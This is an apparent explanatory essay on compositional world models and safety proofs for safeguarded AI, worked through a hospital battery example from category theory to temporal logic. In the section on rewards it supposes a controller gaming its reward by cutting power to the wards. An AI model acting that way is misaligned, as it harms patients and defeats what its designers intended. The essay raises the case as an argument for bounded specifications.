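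In a *Markov category*, the boxes may be random. A wire can split, which copies a value, or end, which discards it. Discarding a box's output is the same as discarding its input, because the probabilities of the outputs add up to 1. Suppose a box cuts the power with probability 1/2, and its output wire splits to feed two wards. Both wards lose power together with probability 1/2. If each ward has its own copy of the box, both lose power with probability 1/4. The two diagrams are equivalent only if the box involves no randomness. An auditor can therefore see from the diagram whether two parts of a model depend on the same random event.

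### Wiring outputs to inputs

One way to join systems is to connect the outputs of one to the inputs of another. A *Moore machine* is a simple type of system built for this. It has a set of states S, a set of inputs I and a set of outputs O, with two functions:

u : S × I → S and r : S → O.

The update u gives the next state, and the readout r gives the output. The output depends only on the present state, so we can wire machines in a loop without a circular definition. We first read all the outputs, then pass them along the wires, then update all the states.

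This also means a machine reacts one step late. Suppose the ambulance is charging when a power cut begins, and the controller is a Moore machine that unplugs it when the meter shows a cut. With hourly steps, the controller receives the meter reading during the first hour, but its output changes only in the second. The ambulance charges for an hour of the cut, long enough for the hospital to fail its specification. With quarter-hour steps, the ambulance draws only 0.5 kWh during the delay, and the battery still holds 1.5 kWh after four hours.

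A *wiring diagram* for Moore machines also consists of two functions. One computes the outputs of the whole from the outputs of the parts, and the other computes the inputs of the parts from the outside input and the parts' outputs. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, wire together two counters that can each show only 0 or 1. The first counter's output is the second one's input. If the first receives a 1 at every step, the pair cycles through 00, 10, 01 and 11, so together they count to four.

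The same wiring diagrams work for other kinds of machine. If u returns a set of possible next states, the machine is nondeterministic. If it returns a probability distribution, we get a decision process, and if it returns a rate of change, we get a differential equation with inputs.

### Gluing shared parts

The division into inputs and outputs suits engineered devices better than natural systems. Baez (2025), in *Double Categories of Open Systems*, cites a principle from physics that if one system can affect another, the second can also affect the first. When systems affect each other, it is often easier to glue their models together at a part they share.

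*Petri nets* are a common example. A Petri net has *places*, which hold tokens, and *transitions*, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. Libkind and Myers use two small nets to model an infection. In the first, a transition takes one susceptible person and one infected person and returns two infected people. In the second, an infected person becomes a recovered one. Both nets have a place for infected people, and gluing these two places together gives the standard model of an epidemic with susceptible, infected and recovered people.

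With a rate for each transition, a Petri net also stands for a set of differential equations. A transition happens at a speed proportional to the product of the amounts in its input places. Let S and I be the numbers of susceptible and infected people. The first net gives I′ = βSI, and the second gives I′ = −γI, where β and γ are the rates. Gluing adds the two effects on the shared place:

I′ = βSI − γI.

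If 100 people are susceptible and 10 are infected, then β = 0.002 and γ = 0.1 per day give two new infections and one recovery a day.

We get the same equation whether we glue the nets before or after translating them. A translation between categories that preserves composition in this way is a *functor*. Functors help with the hospital's original problem because we can translate a battery model and an epidemic model into differential equations and then join them, while the epidemiologists keep their diagrams.

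### Sharing variables

A third approach describes a system by the set of all behaviours its variables could show. To join two systems, we identify some of their variables and keep only the behaviours that both systems allow. Libkind and Myers trace this to the control theorist Jan Willems. (Baez counts gluing as variable sharing too, but Libkind and Myers treat them separately.)

For example, suppose the battery's voltage V falls as the current A rises, so that V = 54 − 0.1A, and the wards' equipment requires V = 1.25A. Each equation has infinitely many solutions, but the only one that satisfies both is 40 amperes at 50 volts, which gives the 2 kW that the wards draw. The battery and the equipment determine both values jointly, so neither variable is an input or an output.

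Sharing variables can also produce a model with no behaviours. If the wards' team adds a requirement that the voltage never falls below 52, no pair of values satisfies every team's requirements. Every safety claim about the joined model is then trivially true, as it is for a hybrid program with no runs.

### The double operadic theory of systems

Libkind and Myers' *double operadic theory of systems* (DOTS), which ARIA funded and later chose as the core of its shared language, covers all three approaches. It has no single definition of a system. Instead, it lists what any theory of systems must supply:

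| | Moore machines | Petri nets |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | a set of inputs and a set of outputs | a set of ports |
| System | states, an update and a readout | places and transitions, with a place for each port |
| Interaction | a wiring diagram from outputs to inputs | a diagram of which ports to join and which to leave exposed |
| Map between systems | a function on states that respects updates and readouts | functions on places and transitions that respect what each transition takes and returns |

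Maps compare systems. For example, a map can send susceptible and recovered people to a single group, which gives a simpler model in which people can catch the disease again. A history of a system is also a map, from a clock with states 0, 1, 2 and so on to the system. A map from the clock to the battery assigns a charge to each time, and each charge must follow from the one before under the battery's update rule. The sequence 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 satisfies this if the wards draw 2 kWh an hour.

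This clock doesn't work for random systems, because a map out of it requires every step to be deterministic. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (Lynch, Myers and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a clock that produces a growing stream of random seeds. Maps out of the new clock match the usual definition of a random process. The paper also gives a similar construction for nondeterministic systems.

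A *double category* has two kinds of arrow, while an ordinary category has only one. Here, the two kinds are interactions, which combine systems, and maps, which compare them. Interactions are drawn horizontally and maps vertically, and a square between them shows that a map and an interaction are compatible. Suppose we have a map from a detailed battery model to a simple one, and another from a detailed model of the wards to a simple one. If both maps are compatible with the wiring, we automatically get a map from the detailed model of the battery and wards together to the simple one, so engineers don't have to compare the two large models from scratch.

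Some earlier frameworks described how to combine systems but had no maps between them, and others allowed maps only between systems with the same interface. The latter exclude histories, since the clock and the battery have different interfaces. Double categories also suit gluing, because they allow for results that have the same structure but are not strictly equal. For example, gluing A to B and then to C may give the parts different labels from gluing B to C first.

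### Assumptions and guarantees

Joining models is useful for safety only if we can also join the proofs about them. A component is rarely safe in every environment, so we have to assume something about its inputs to prove it safe. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1985, each component has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, fit this into DOTS. Let φ be a condition on the states of a Moore machine, α an assumption about its inputs and γ a guarantee about its outputs. The machine is *certified* if, for every state s and input i,

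φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i)), and φ(s) implies γ(r(s)).

In words, a safe state with a permitted input leads to another safe state, and every safe state gives a guaranteed output.

For example, suppose an energy store has charge x and a charger supplies an amount u. At each step, the store updates x to x/2 + u, and the charger updates u to x/2. Each has access to the other's current value.

- The store assumes that u is between 0 and 5. If x is between 0 and 10, its next value is at most 10/2 + 5 = 10, so it can guarantee that x stays between 0 and 10.
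- The charger assumes that x is between 0 and 10. Its next value is at most 10/2 = 5, so it can guarantee that u stays between 0 and 5.

Each component guarantees exactly the bound that the other assumes. If both bounds hold at the start, they therefore hold at every later step. The argument is not circular, because each component relies only on the other's bound at the *previous* step.

Capucci and Myers' first rule, COMP, covers any number of machines. It requires each machine to be certified and the wiring to pass two checks. First, the machines' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside, must imply every machine's assumption. Second, the machines' guarantees must imply the guarantee for the whole. If the charger sent back x instead of x/2, it could guarantee only that u is at most 10, and the first check would fail at the wire into the store, so an engineer would know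 where to look. If a new charger keeps the old guarantee under the same assumption, nobody has to redo the proof about the store.

The second rule, SUBST, transfers a proof from a simple machine to a more detailed one. If σ maps a machine to a simpler one, and the simpler one is certified for φ, then the original is certified for the condition φ(σ(s)). The rule translates the assumption and guarantee in the same way. For example, a detailed model might track 1,000 battery cells separately, and σ could add up their charges. If the total always behaves like the charge in the simple model, a proof that the simple battery keeps at least 2 kWh also proves that the 1,000 cells together keep at least 2 kWh.

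Both rules follow from the fact that the two implications in the definition of "certified" have the same form as the two functions of a Moore machine. A certified machine is therefore itself a Moore machine, in a category whose objects are sets with a condition attached, and the general theory of wiring applies to it.

We can now connect the hospital's models. We proved earlier that the battery holds at least 1.2 kWh after four hours, on the assumption that the wards draw at most 2.2 kW. Suppose the wards draw 1.8 kW plus 0.02 kW for each patient on a ventilator. The assumption then holds if there are at most 20 such patients, which the epidemic model has to guarantee.

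It probably can't do so with certainty. If it shows that the number exceeds 20 with probability at most 0.03, we can add this to the 0.0625 probability that the cut lasts longer than four hours. The battery then empties with probability at most 0.0925, which is within the limit even if epidemics and long power cuts tend to coincide. This step is ordinary probability. Capucci and Myers give safety rules for conditions that are either true or false, and leave quantitative properties of whole histories to future work.

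### Proving that disturbances die out

The store and charger stay within their bounds but never settle at zero. The store passes on half its charge at each step and gets it back one step later, so x + u never changes. If they start at 10 and 0, they approach about 6.7 and 3.3. To prove that a system returns to a target state, engineers use a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from the target that shrinks over time.

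For a system with inputs, the measure may grow while something disturbs the system, but only as much as the disturbance justifies. Suppose the battery room is x degrees above its target temperature, and x′ = −x + a, where a is heating from outside. Take φ = x² as the measure. Its rate of change is

φ′ = 2x(−x + a) = −2x² + 2ax ≤ a² − x²,

since 2ax is never more than a² + x². If the outside heating stops, the distance shrinks to zero. This property, in which small disturbances have small effects and their effects fade, is called *input-to-state stability*.

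Now let the battery room heat the room next door, whose temperature is y degrees above target, with y′ = −y + x/2. By the same calculation, y² changes at a rate of at most x²/4 − y². For both rooms together,

(x² + y²)′ ≤ a² − (3/4)x² − y².

The connection uses up a quarter of the first room's x² term, but enough remains for the combined distance to shrink when a is zero.

Capucci and Myers prove the general version for systems of differential equations. A system is locally input-to-state stable exactly when it has a certificate of a particular form, and these certificates combine through wiring diagrams. Each certificate has a *slack* λ, which measures how much of the shrinking its connections may use up. The combined certificate proves stability if t − λ(t) increases from zero without limit as t grows, and if the outside assumption depends only on the outside input. Slacks add up as connections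 accumulate, so the total slack in a large system can become too large to meet the first condition.

To use the result, someone still has to find the Lyapunov functions and choose how to weight them. If the second room had y′ = −y + 2x, the connection would contribute 4x², more than the x² available, so the simple sum would not prove stability. The rooms would still be stable, and we could prove it by giving y² a weight of 1/8, which reduces the contribution to x²/2.

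### Epidemic models in use

People have used this kind of composition mainly in epidemiology. Many public health modellers work with *stock-and-flow diagrams*, in which boxes (stocks) represent groups of people and thick arrows (flows) represent movement between them. Unlike in the Petri nets above, a flow's rate can be any continuous function of the stocks.

Baez and colleagues built StockFlow, a software package that composes such diagrams. They demonstrated it on a simplified version of a COVID-19 model that the province of Saskatchewan used for daily reporting and the Public Health Agency of Canada used for weekly reports on all ten provinces. They assembled the simplified version from three parts, one for the course of the disease and hospital stays, one for vaccination and one for people who never develop symptoms. The software joined the parts at the groups they shared, such as people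 exposed to the virus, then produced the differential equations and simulated them.

The package keeps a diagram separate from its interpretation. Older tools treat every diagram as a set of differential equations, but the same diagram can also describe people moving one at a time at random. The second interpretation could be useful for a small hospital, where a few extra patients make a difference. Baez reports that another team used open Petri nets to recreate part of the UK's main COVID model, and that StockFlow now has a web interface where several people can work.

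These examples are real models, but they test only part of what the hospital needs. All three parts of the Canadian model were stock-and-flow diagrams, so joining them did not require combining different modelling traditions, and the result was a simulation without a safety proof. Modular epidemic software also does not need category theory. *MEmilio* (2026) describes a package that brings together several types of epidemic model, from differential equations to simulated individuals, so that researchers can compare their assumptions. The case for the categorical approach must therefore come from its guarantees about what a joined model means.

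Modellers can follow a correct gluing rule and still join the wrong groups. In the Canadian model, one group contains infectious people with symptoms and another contains those without. If the vaccination team's "infected" group included both, gluing it to the group with symptoms would give a legal diagram with wrong equations. Li and colleagues suggest letting modellers treat two variables as the same only if their units match. This check would catch many mistakes but not this one, because both groups are measured in people.

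### When the parts don't determine the whole

Some properties of a whole system can't be worked out from the same properties of its parts. *Open Petri Nets* (2018) gives a counterexample about *reachability*, the question of which states a system can get to. It resembles the way a hospital might buy generator fuel:

1. The facilities office fills in an order.
2. The finance office approves it.
3. The facilities office confirms delivery.
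4. The finance office pays.

Suppose we summarise each office by which incoming documents can lead to which outgoing ones, then chain the two summaries together. The chain covers only documents that go from facilities to finance once. An order needs to go back and forth between the offices before payment, so the chained summaries imply that no new order can lead to a payment.

This error is dangerous for safety because, if the payment were a harmful event, an auditor would wrongly conclude that it could never happen. *An Open Petri Net Implementation of Gene Regulatory Networks* (2019) describes the result as an approximation from below, meaning that everything it lists is reachable but some reachable states may be missing. Recording every process inside each office avoids the problem, and *Open Petri Nets* shows that these full records compose exactly. However, somebody then has to search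 the combined record, which may be enormous.

Assume-guarantee reasoning is conservative, so it can fail to prove some true facts. For the store and charger, the separate bounds imply only that x + u is at most 15. If x + u starts at 10, it stays at 10, but no bound on x alone or u alone can express this. A specification that limits x + u to 12 is therefore true, but we can't derive it from those bounds. Libkind and Myers acknowledge that a composite's behaviour doesn't always follow from its components, but they think it is still worth deriving what we can and studying the difference.

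### Is the theory ahead of its uses?

One can accept all of these theorems and still doubt that double categories will help a hospital's engineers. Baez and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was still challenging to turn these ideas into useful software that its intended users would embrace. In 2025, Baez observed that open Petri nets with rates had not yet led to the hoped-for new theorems in chemistry, partly because few people had tried. He also noted that the epidemiology software did not make its double categories explicit, although a newer platform, CatColab, uses them in a different way.

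The foundations are also still changing. *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (Lambert, Myers and Patterson, 2026) points out a flaw in Myers' 2021 formulation, which treated composition as strictly associative in cases where it isn't. DOTS had already avoided that problem, and the new paper gives another formulation. Such changes are normal in a young theory and don't cast doubt on the small examples above, which anyone can check by hand. But they make it risky to build a large tool on one version of the definitions.

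Assume-guarantee reasoning still lacks software. Capucci and Myers concentrate on the algebra and say they look forward to practical implementations. A tool would have to find suitable assumptions as well as check them, and their rules don't include a way to choose the 10 and the 5 for the store and charger. Engineers who write the models could often suggest such bounds without learning category theory, since they already know what their equipment can tolerate.

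## When one model may stand in for another

Engineers often prove something about a simple model and want the result to hold for a more detailed or newer one. The substitution rule covers simple models that match the detailed one exactly, but few do. In his 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple asked for a language that could state and verify three relationships between models: exact simulation, sound abstraction and approximation. They differ in which conclusions carry over from one model to the other.

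### Simulation and bisimulation

One model *simulates* another if it can match every step the other takes. To show that model N simulates model M, we need a relation between their states that relates their starting states. Related states must produce the same output. If s is related to t and M can step from s to s′, then N must be able to step from t to some t′ related to s′. Every history of M then has a matching history of N, so if N never reaches a harmful state, neither does M.

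A *bisimulation* is a relation that meets these conditions in both directions. Requiring one is stricter than requiring the same histories. Suppose that in the second hour of a power cut, staff use spare power for either the lifts or the ambulance. In one model they decide then, and in another they decide before the cut begins. Both models allow the same histories, and the late-decision model simulates the early-decision one. The early-decision model can't simulate the late-decision one, because its first step rules out one option. The difference matters if staff can watch the controller during the first hour and choose accordingly.

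*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) gives a version for probabilistic models that compares states within one model. Two states are equivalent if, for every action, they give each output with the same probability and have the same total probability of moving into each class of equivalent states. An AI system acting on the model could not detect whether equivalent states had been merged.

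The battery's Markov chain has 11 states. If the only output is whether the battery is empty, we can merge the four states in which the supply has returned with some charge left, because nothing further happens in them. We can merge the two empty states for the same reason. The other five states, with the supply off and 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2 kWh left, must stay separate. The 2 kWh state is the only one of these from which the battery is certain to empty within the hour. The 4 kWh state is the only one with a probability of 1/2 of moving to the 2 kWh state, and the same reasoning separates the remaining levels up to 10 kWh. The merged chain has seven states and still gives a probability of exactly 0.0625 that the battery empties.

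Bisimulation doesn't always produce the smallest model. Suppose a state stands for "10 or 6 kWh, with equal probability". Its predictions are the average of those from the 10 kWh and 6 kWh states, so we could delete it and send half of its incoming probability to each, even though it isn't equivalent to either. In other cases, removing a state requires negative weights. Rosas and colleagues show that if we accept negative "probabilities", we can always remove this kind of redundancy, but then nobody can simulate the model's states or make much sense of them. The reduction therefore doesn't seem worthwhile for a model that auditors have to read.

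### Sound abstraction and the three-level battery

To shrink the battery model further, we have to give up exactness. A *sound abstraction* is a simpler model that allows every behaviour the detailed model allows, and perhaps more. Dalrymple and colleagues define it in a footnote. The detailed model has states X and a rule f that gives a distribution over the next state. The simpler model has states A and a rule g. A relation a lists, for each detailed state, the simple states that may represent it. The condition is

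f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

where each side reads from left to right. On the left, we run the detailed model for one step and then simplify the result. On the right, we simplify first and then run the simple model. Whatever the left side can produce, the right side must allow.

Suppose we merge the charge levels into "high" (10, 8 and 6 kWh), "low" (4 and 2) and "empty" (0), and call the supply's return "safe". The condition tells us what the simple model must allow in the next hour:

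| Present level | What may happen in the next hour | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| high | safe with probability 1/2, otherwise still high | 10 and 8 kWh |
| high | safe with probability 1/2, otherwise low | 6 kWh |
| low | safe with probability 1/2, otherwise still low | 4 kWh |
| low | empty for certain | 2 kWh |

In the footnote, g returns a single distribution, which would allow only one row per level. Here g must return a set of distributions, as world models do in the same paper's main definition.

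A proof about the simple model must cover the worst choice of row in every hour. In the worst case, a full battery is low after one hour, with probability 1/2, and empty after the next. The upper bound on the probability of emptying is therefore 0.5, while the detailed model gives 0.0625. The bound is sound, but it's useless to a hospital with a limit of 0.1. It comes from a history that no real battery could have, since a battery with 10 kWh can't be down to 2 kWh an hour later. The way to remove such histories is to split the levels again:

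| Levels | Upper bound on emptying |
|---|---|
| 10–8–6, 4–2 | 0.5 |
| 10–8–6, 4, 2 | 0.25 |
| 10–8, 6, 4, 2 | 0.125 |
| 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 0.0625 |

This hospital needs every level, because even the last remaining merger doubles the bound, which then exceeds the limit. A hospital with a limit of 0.3 could stop at the second row. The detail a model needs therefore depends on the specification as well as the system.

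A model that averages over the merged levels, instead of allowing for the worst, can't support a safety proof because it understates the risk from some of them. If we treat the three high levels as equally likely, and the two low levels too, the probability of emptying from "high" is 1/6. That is too high for a full battery but too low for one that starts the cut with 6 kWh, for which the true probability is 1/4.

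A sound abstraction supports upper bounds on the probability of harm, but not comparisons. A 12 kWh battery halves the true risk, but 12 kWh also counts as "high", so the three-level model gives 0.5 for both batteries. In its programme notebook, ARIA (2026) argues that comparisons between scenarios in a model of a semiconductor factory remain valid because every scenario shares the same simplifications. This does not follow in general, since the two batteries also share the same simplifications and the model still misses the difference in risk.

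### Behavioural distance

Even a slight difference in behaviour breaks bisimulation. If the supply returns with probability 0.5 each hour in one model and 0.49 in another, the two models' full-battery states aren't bisimilar. A *behavioural distance* instead measures how much two states differ, and is 0 when they are bisimilar.

To calculate it for the battery, we begin with a distance of 1 between any empty state and any state that isn't empty, and 0 between all other pairs. We then compare what happens in the next hour. The new distance between two states is the cost of the cheapest way to turn one's distribution over next states into the other's, where moving an amount of probability costs that amount times the current distance it moves. (This cost is the *Kantorovich distance*.) We repeat the step until the numbers stop changing. For the two models above, they settle as follows:

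- With 2 kWh and the supply off, both models go to "empty" for certain, so the distance is 0.
- With 4 kWh, the models agree except for 0.01 of the probability, which goes to "safe" in one and to 2 kWh in the other. Those two states are at distance 1, because one is about to become empty and the other never will, so the result is 0.01.
- With 6 kWh, half the probability moves between the two 4 kWh states and 0.01 moves between "safe" and 4 kWh. This gives 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.51 = 0.0101.
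- With 8 and 10 kWh, the same calculation gives about 0.0077 and 0.0052.

The probabilities of emptying therefore differ by at most 0.0052. If the probability is proved to be at most 0.0625 in the first model, it is at most 0.068 in the second, and the hospital still passes. The earlier calculation, with an error of 0.01 per hour, allowed anything to happen after an error, and the bound rose by almost 0.05. The distance adds only about a tenth of that, because it depends on where the misplaced probability goes.

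If models also leave choices open, we need a distance between sets of distributions. In his call, Dalrymple suggests combining a distance between single distributions with the *Hausdorff distance*, which measures how far an option in one set can be from the nearest option in the other. Rosas and colleagues caution that merging states that are merely close changes the probabilities of outcomes, so anyone who merges them must add the resulting error to the final bound.

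For a large hospital model, we would rather derive the distance from the parts than calculate it over all the joint states. Filippo Bonchi's team at the University of Pisa is working on a general theory of such distances with ARIA funding. The project is part of Dalrymple's programme, and one of its aims, according to ARIA, is to bound the behaviour of black boxes. *A Diagrammatic Axiomatisation of Behavioural Distance of Nondeterministic Processes* (2026) gives rules for bounding the distance between two string diagrams and proves the rules complete, which means they can derive every true bound. The result is for nondeterministic processes, so it doesn't yet apply to the battery's random supply.

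### From ions to hospitals

Sound abstractions can be chained. If a model of the battery soundly abstracts a model of its cells, and a model of the hospital soundly abstracts one that contains the battery, then a safety proof about the hospital model also applies to the cells. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building models at several scales in this way, much as science treats fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. Each abstraction needs to be proved sound only once, and later projects can reuse the proof.

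The modeller has to decide what to leave out at each scale. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a robot whose world model could in principle include the quantum dynamics of the whole planet. They propose keeping only what affects the relationship between the robot's actions and what it receives in return. This works well for testing an AI system, but it can remove distinctions that a safety proof needs. If a patient's ventilator fails in a ward without sensors, the controller receives the same readings as before, and a model reduced in this way could represent the working and failed ventilator as the same state. To prevent this, the modeller has to include among the outcomes everything the specification mentions, whether or not the AI system can observe it.

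The later paper *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) deals with models made of several connected parts. It characterises when a block of parts can be merged into one without changing the behaviour visible from outside, and gives methods for splitting a single large model into parts. The results cover only networks without feedback. A controller that reads the battery's charge and decides how much to draw from it forms a feedback loop, so the hospital would need an extension of these results.

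The most ambitious chain would end in fundamental physics. The second-highest level on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models is for models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law. For the battery, this would require a formal statement of the laws that govern its ions and electrons, a relation that specifies which arrangements of particles count as "8 kWh", and a proof that each of these arrangements leads to something the battery model allows.

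That proof would fail for the models used so far. In some of the arrangements that count as 8 kWh, a thread of metal has almost grown across a cell and is about to short-circuit it. The charge may then drop to nothing within minutes, which the equation c′ = −2 doesn't allow. The modeller would have to include sudden failure in the battery model or exclude such arrangements, and excluding them requires evidence about this particular battery. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physical law alone isn't always enough. Their example is toxicity, which depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law.

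They also expect an immense computational burden. The methods are incomplete even at larger scales. ARIA's notebook describes formal guarantees for models with continuous states and random dynamics as an open research problem.

### A proof never reaches the world itself

Every proof in the chain relates one mathematical model to another, however long the chain is. No theorem can show that the world conforms to the last model. A critic could therefore say that the chain proves nothing about a real hospital.

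Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the chain can end in theories that deserve our confidence. Physics is unfinished, but they see good reason to believe that its best theories are completely accurate in certain domains. Quantum gravity, for example, appears irrelevant to present AI systems. The specification can then require that the system never leave those domains.

I find this convincing for the laws but not for the starting conditions. Electromagnetism is well established, but someone may well doubt that the battery in the basement still holds 10 kWh. That claim needs measurements, and the run-time checks described earlier can catch some errors in it. The chain still replaces the vague claim that the hospital is safe with narrower ones that a technician can test.

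### What a small change should cost

A model of a working hospital will change every week. Dalrymple's call requires that a small change to one component cause only small changes in the whole model and its proof certificates. Dalrymple's 2024 report on the programme's early discussions, *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report*, finds that existing languages for digital twins (detailed computer models of real equipment) can't adequately manage versions of probabilistic models, let alone versions of proofs about them.

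How the new model relates to the old one determines how much work a change requires. The battery proof from the earlier sections assumes that the wards draw at most 2.2 kW. If new equipment behaves exactly like the old, all the proofs stand. If the wards draw up to 2.1 kW with the new equipment, someone has to prove that limit, but the assumption still holds and nothing else changes. If they draw up to 2.4 kW, the battery proof has to be redone, and it shows that 0.4 kWh remains after four hours instead of 1.2. Because the battery still isn't empty, no further proofs need redoing. If the change is instead a new estimate of 0.49 for the return of the supply, adding 0.0052 to the old bound is enough.

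### Merging two people's changes

Version control software records successive versions of a document and merges changes that people make separately. The most common system, git, compares text line by line, so it can report differences between two models that mean the same thing, for example when they list the same variables in a different order. For reasons like this, Lynch (2023) argues in *Structured Version Control for Scientific Models* that neither git nor ordinary databases suit scientific models.

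Two changes are more dangerous when they fit together as text but not in meaning. Suppose the hospital has a 12 kWh battery, which empties with probability 0.03125. One engineer replaces it in the model with a 10 kWh battery, which raises the probability to 0.0625. Another keeps the 12 kWh battery but allows an hour of ambulance charging, which also raises the probability to 0.0625. Each version meets the specification. The changes are on different lines, so git merges them without a warning, and the battery in the merged model empties with probability 0.125.

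Programmers call this a *semantic conflict*. *On the Correctness of Software Merge* (2026) reviews methods for detecting such conflicts in ordinary programs, including one by Sousa and others that verifies whether a merge is free of them. In the revised thesis for ARIA's programme, Ammann wants merges to operate on the structure of models and proofs instead of their text, and the system to identify the constraint that a conflict violates, which for the two engineers would be the limit of 0.1. She also wants checking to be incremental, so that the system doesn't have to recheck everything when someone adds a fact.

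Lynch's proposal uses category theory. The objects are models and the arrows are *patches*, which turn one model into another. To merge two patches, we take their *pushout*, which contains both sets of changes and one copy of everything neither patch changed. Some pairs of patches contradict each other and have no pushout, so the system may need extra objects that represent unresolved conflicts. A hospital needs models built from smaller models, which Lynch left as further work.

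In this scheme, if two people each add an item to a model, the merged model contains two new items. That is often right. But suppose the battery team and the wards team both notice that the model lacks the hospital's emergency generator, and each adds it. The merged model has two generators, and a verifier may approve a policy that needs more power than the real hospital has.

The remedy is to give things in the world names that the teams share, as Liell-Cock and Staton do for unknown probabilities. Staton leads an ARIA project at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI* dates the project from October 2024 to September 2026 and describes semantic version control as the basis for its work on imprecise probability and random dynamical systems. IMP partly addresses the naming problem by checking for names that clash, but to merge two versions of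 a model, a system must also recognise when the same name is intended.

Researchers disagree about how much of this a first version needs. In an email discussion started by Dougherty (2024), *version controlling worldmodels in safeguarded AI*, Dougherty thought that git, with a file that fixes the exact version of every component, would be enough for a prototype. Lynch replied that the lack of a better theory would burden the entire programme if one wasn't ready by the second or third version. Dalrymple described a way to record which parts of a model each version adds or deletes, but conceded that this method is still syntactic in a deeper sense. A more advanced method would look for ways to rewrite two changed models until they have the same meaning, but he doubted that his programme would need it.

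He is probably right in the case of the two engineers. Running the verifier again after the merge would reveal the probability of 0.125, however crude the merge was. But it would not reveal that the merged model has two generators where the hospital has one, because the model is consistent and the proof about it is valid. Someone who knows the hospital would have to notice that error.

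## Languages for safety specifications

So far, the battery's safety specification has been an English sentence: the probability that the battery empties during a power cut must be at most 0.1. A verifier needs a formula that refers to the same states and trajectories as the world model.

A set of labels usually links the specification to the world model. The modeller puts the label `empty` on every state in which the battery holds 0 kWh, and `off` on every state in which the supply is off. The specification refers only to the labels, so engineers can replace the battery model without rewriting the specification, as long as the labels keep their meaning. Auditors have to check the labels as well as the formula, because a proof about `empty` would concern the wrong event if the ventilators shut down at 1 kWh.

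### Three temporal logics

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes one trajectory at a time. Its syntax is

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ,

where p is a label. X φ means that φ is true at the next step. φ U χ means that χ becomes true at some step and φ is true at every step before that. Two abbreviations are common: F φ ("eventually φ") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") stands for ¬F¬φ.

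In LTL, the battery requirement is G ¬empty. A trajectory with a two-hour cut satisfies it, but one with a five-hour cut doesn't. A model satisfies an LTL formula only if every trajectory does, so the hospital model fails the requirement, however unlikely a five-hour cut is. LTL can't express the limit of 0.1. It also can't express that an option stays open, for example that staff could unplug the ambulance at any time, because a trajectory records only what they did.

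*Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994, adds probabilities. It is one of the logics that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for safety specifications. Its formulas describe states:

Φ ::= p | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | P≤q [ψ], with ψ ::= X Φ | Φ U Φ | Φ U≤k Φ.

P≤q [ψ] is true in a state if the trajectories from that state that satisfy ψ have a total probability of at most q. P≥q [ψ] requires a probability of at least q. The bound in U≤k means "within k steps". The battery requirement is now P≤0.1 [F empty], which is true for a full battery at the start of a cut because the probability that it eventually runs empty is 0.0625. If the model leaves choices open, the bound must hold under every policy for the formula to be true, so the formula is false when the controller is free to charge the ambulance.

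PCTL can also separate the two readings of the limit that English left unclear. In an hourly model of a whole year, with a label for the start of each cut, they are:

- per cut: P≥1 [G (cut_starts → P≤0.1 [off U empty])]
- per year: P≤0.1 [F≤8760 empty]

With two cuts a year, the first formula is true and the second is false, because the yearly probability is about 0.12.

However, PCTL allows only one temporal operator directly inside each P. It therefore cannot express "the probability that the ambulance charges and the battery later empties", which would need F (charging ∧ F empty) inside P. A larger logic, PCTL*, allows any LTL formula inside P, but checking it takes more computation.

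Neither LTL nor PCTL refers to continuous quantities or to times between steps. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) does. Its basic statements are inequalities such as c ≥ 2, and its operators carry time intervals. The requirement that the battery hold at least 2 kWh for the first four hours is

G[0,4] (c ≥ 2).

An STL formula also has a *robustness*, which measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates it. Here the robustness is the smallest value of c − 2 during the four hours. If the wards draw exactly 2 kW, the robustness is 0, so the battery only just passes. If the ambulance charges for an hour, it is −2. STL cannot express probabilities, so engineers assign a probability to the whole formula. With random noise, the battery satisfies G[0,4] (c > 0) with probability about 0.974.

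### Limits instead of rewards

Much of the AI safety literature describes desirable behaviour with a *reward function*, which gives each step a number, and the AI system tries to maximise the expected total. Dalrymple and colleagues accept bounded reward functions as a special case of a specification, but point out that rewards typically can't express properties in probabilistic temporal logic.

In the battery example, suppose the controller decides at random, at the start of each cut, whether to charge the ambulance for an hour. If it charges with probability p, the battery empties with probability 0.0625 + 0.0625p, so the specification allows any p up to 0.6. Suppose the designers want as much charging as the limit allows, and try to get it with a reward for charging and a penalty for an empty battery. The expected total changes linearly with p, so the best p is 0 or 1, or every p is equally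 good, and no choice of reward and penalty makes 0.6 the only best value.

Dalrymple and colleagues have another reason for excluding unbounded rewards. They want it to be possible to satisfy a specification completely, which relieves the pressure to optimise further. That pressure is dangerous because of *Goodhart's law*: a measure that normally tracks what people want may stop doing so once a system optimises for the measure. For example, a controller rewarded for every kWh left in the battery could increase its reward by cutting power to the wards. Under P≤0.1 [F empty], it gains nothing by reducing the probability of an empty battery below 0.1.

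But a limit relieves less pressure than this suggests, because the controller usually still maximises something else, such as ambulance charging. That pushes the risk up to the limit. At p = 0.6, the hospital has no margin for errors in the model.

### Statements about several runs

Some requirements concern several runs at once and are called *hyperproperties*. Suppose the hospital forbids its controller to favour privately insured patients when it shares out power. No single run can show that the controller broke this rule. The evidence would be a pair of runs with identical medical readings, different insurance records and different actions. For a controller that makes no random choices, the rule is

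for all runs r and r′: G (readings in r = readings in r′) → G (actions in r = actions in r′),

where the readings leave out insurance. Adversarial robustness has a similar form, since it compares a classifier's outputs on two nearly identical images.

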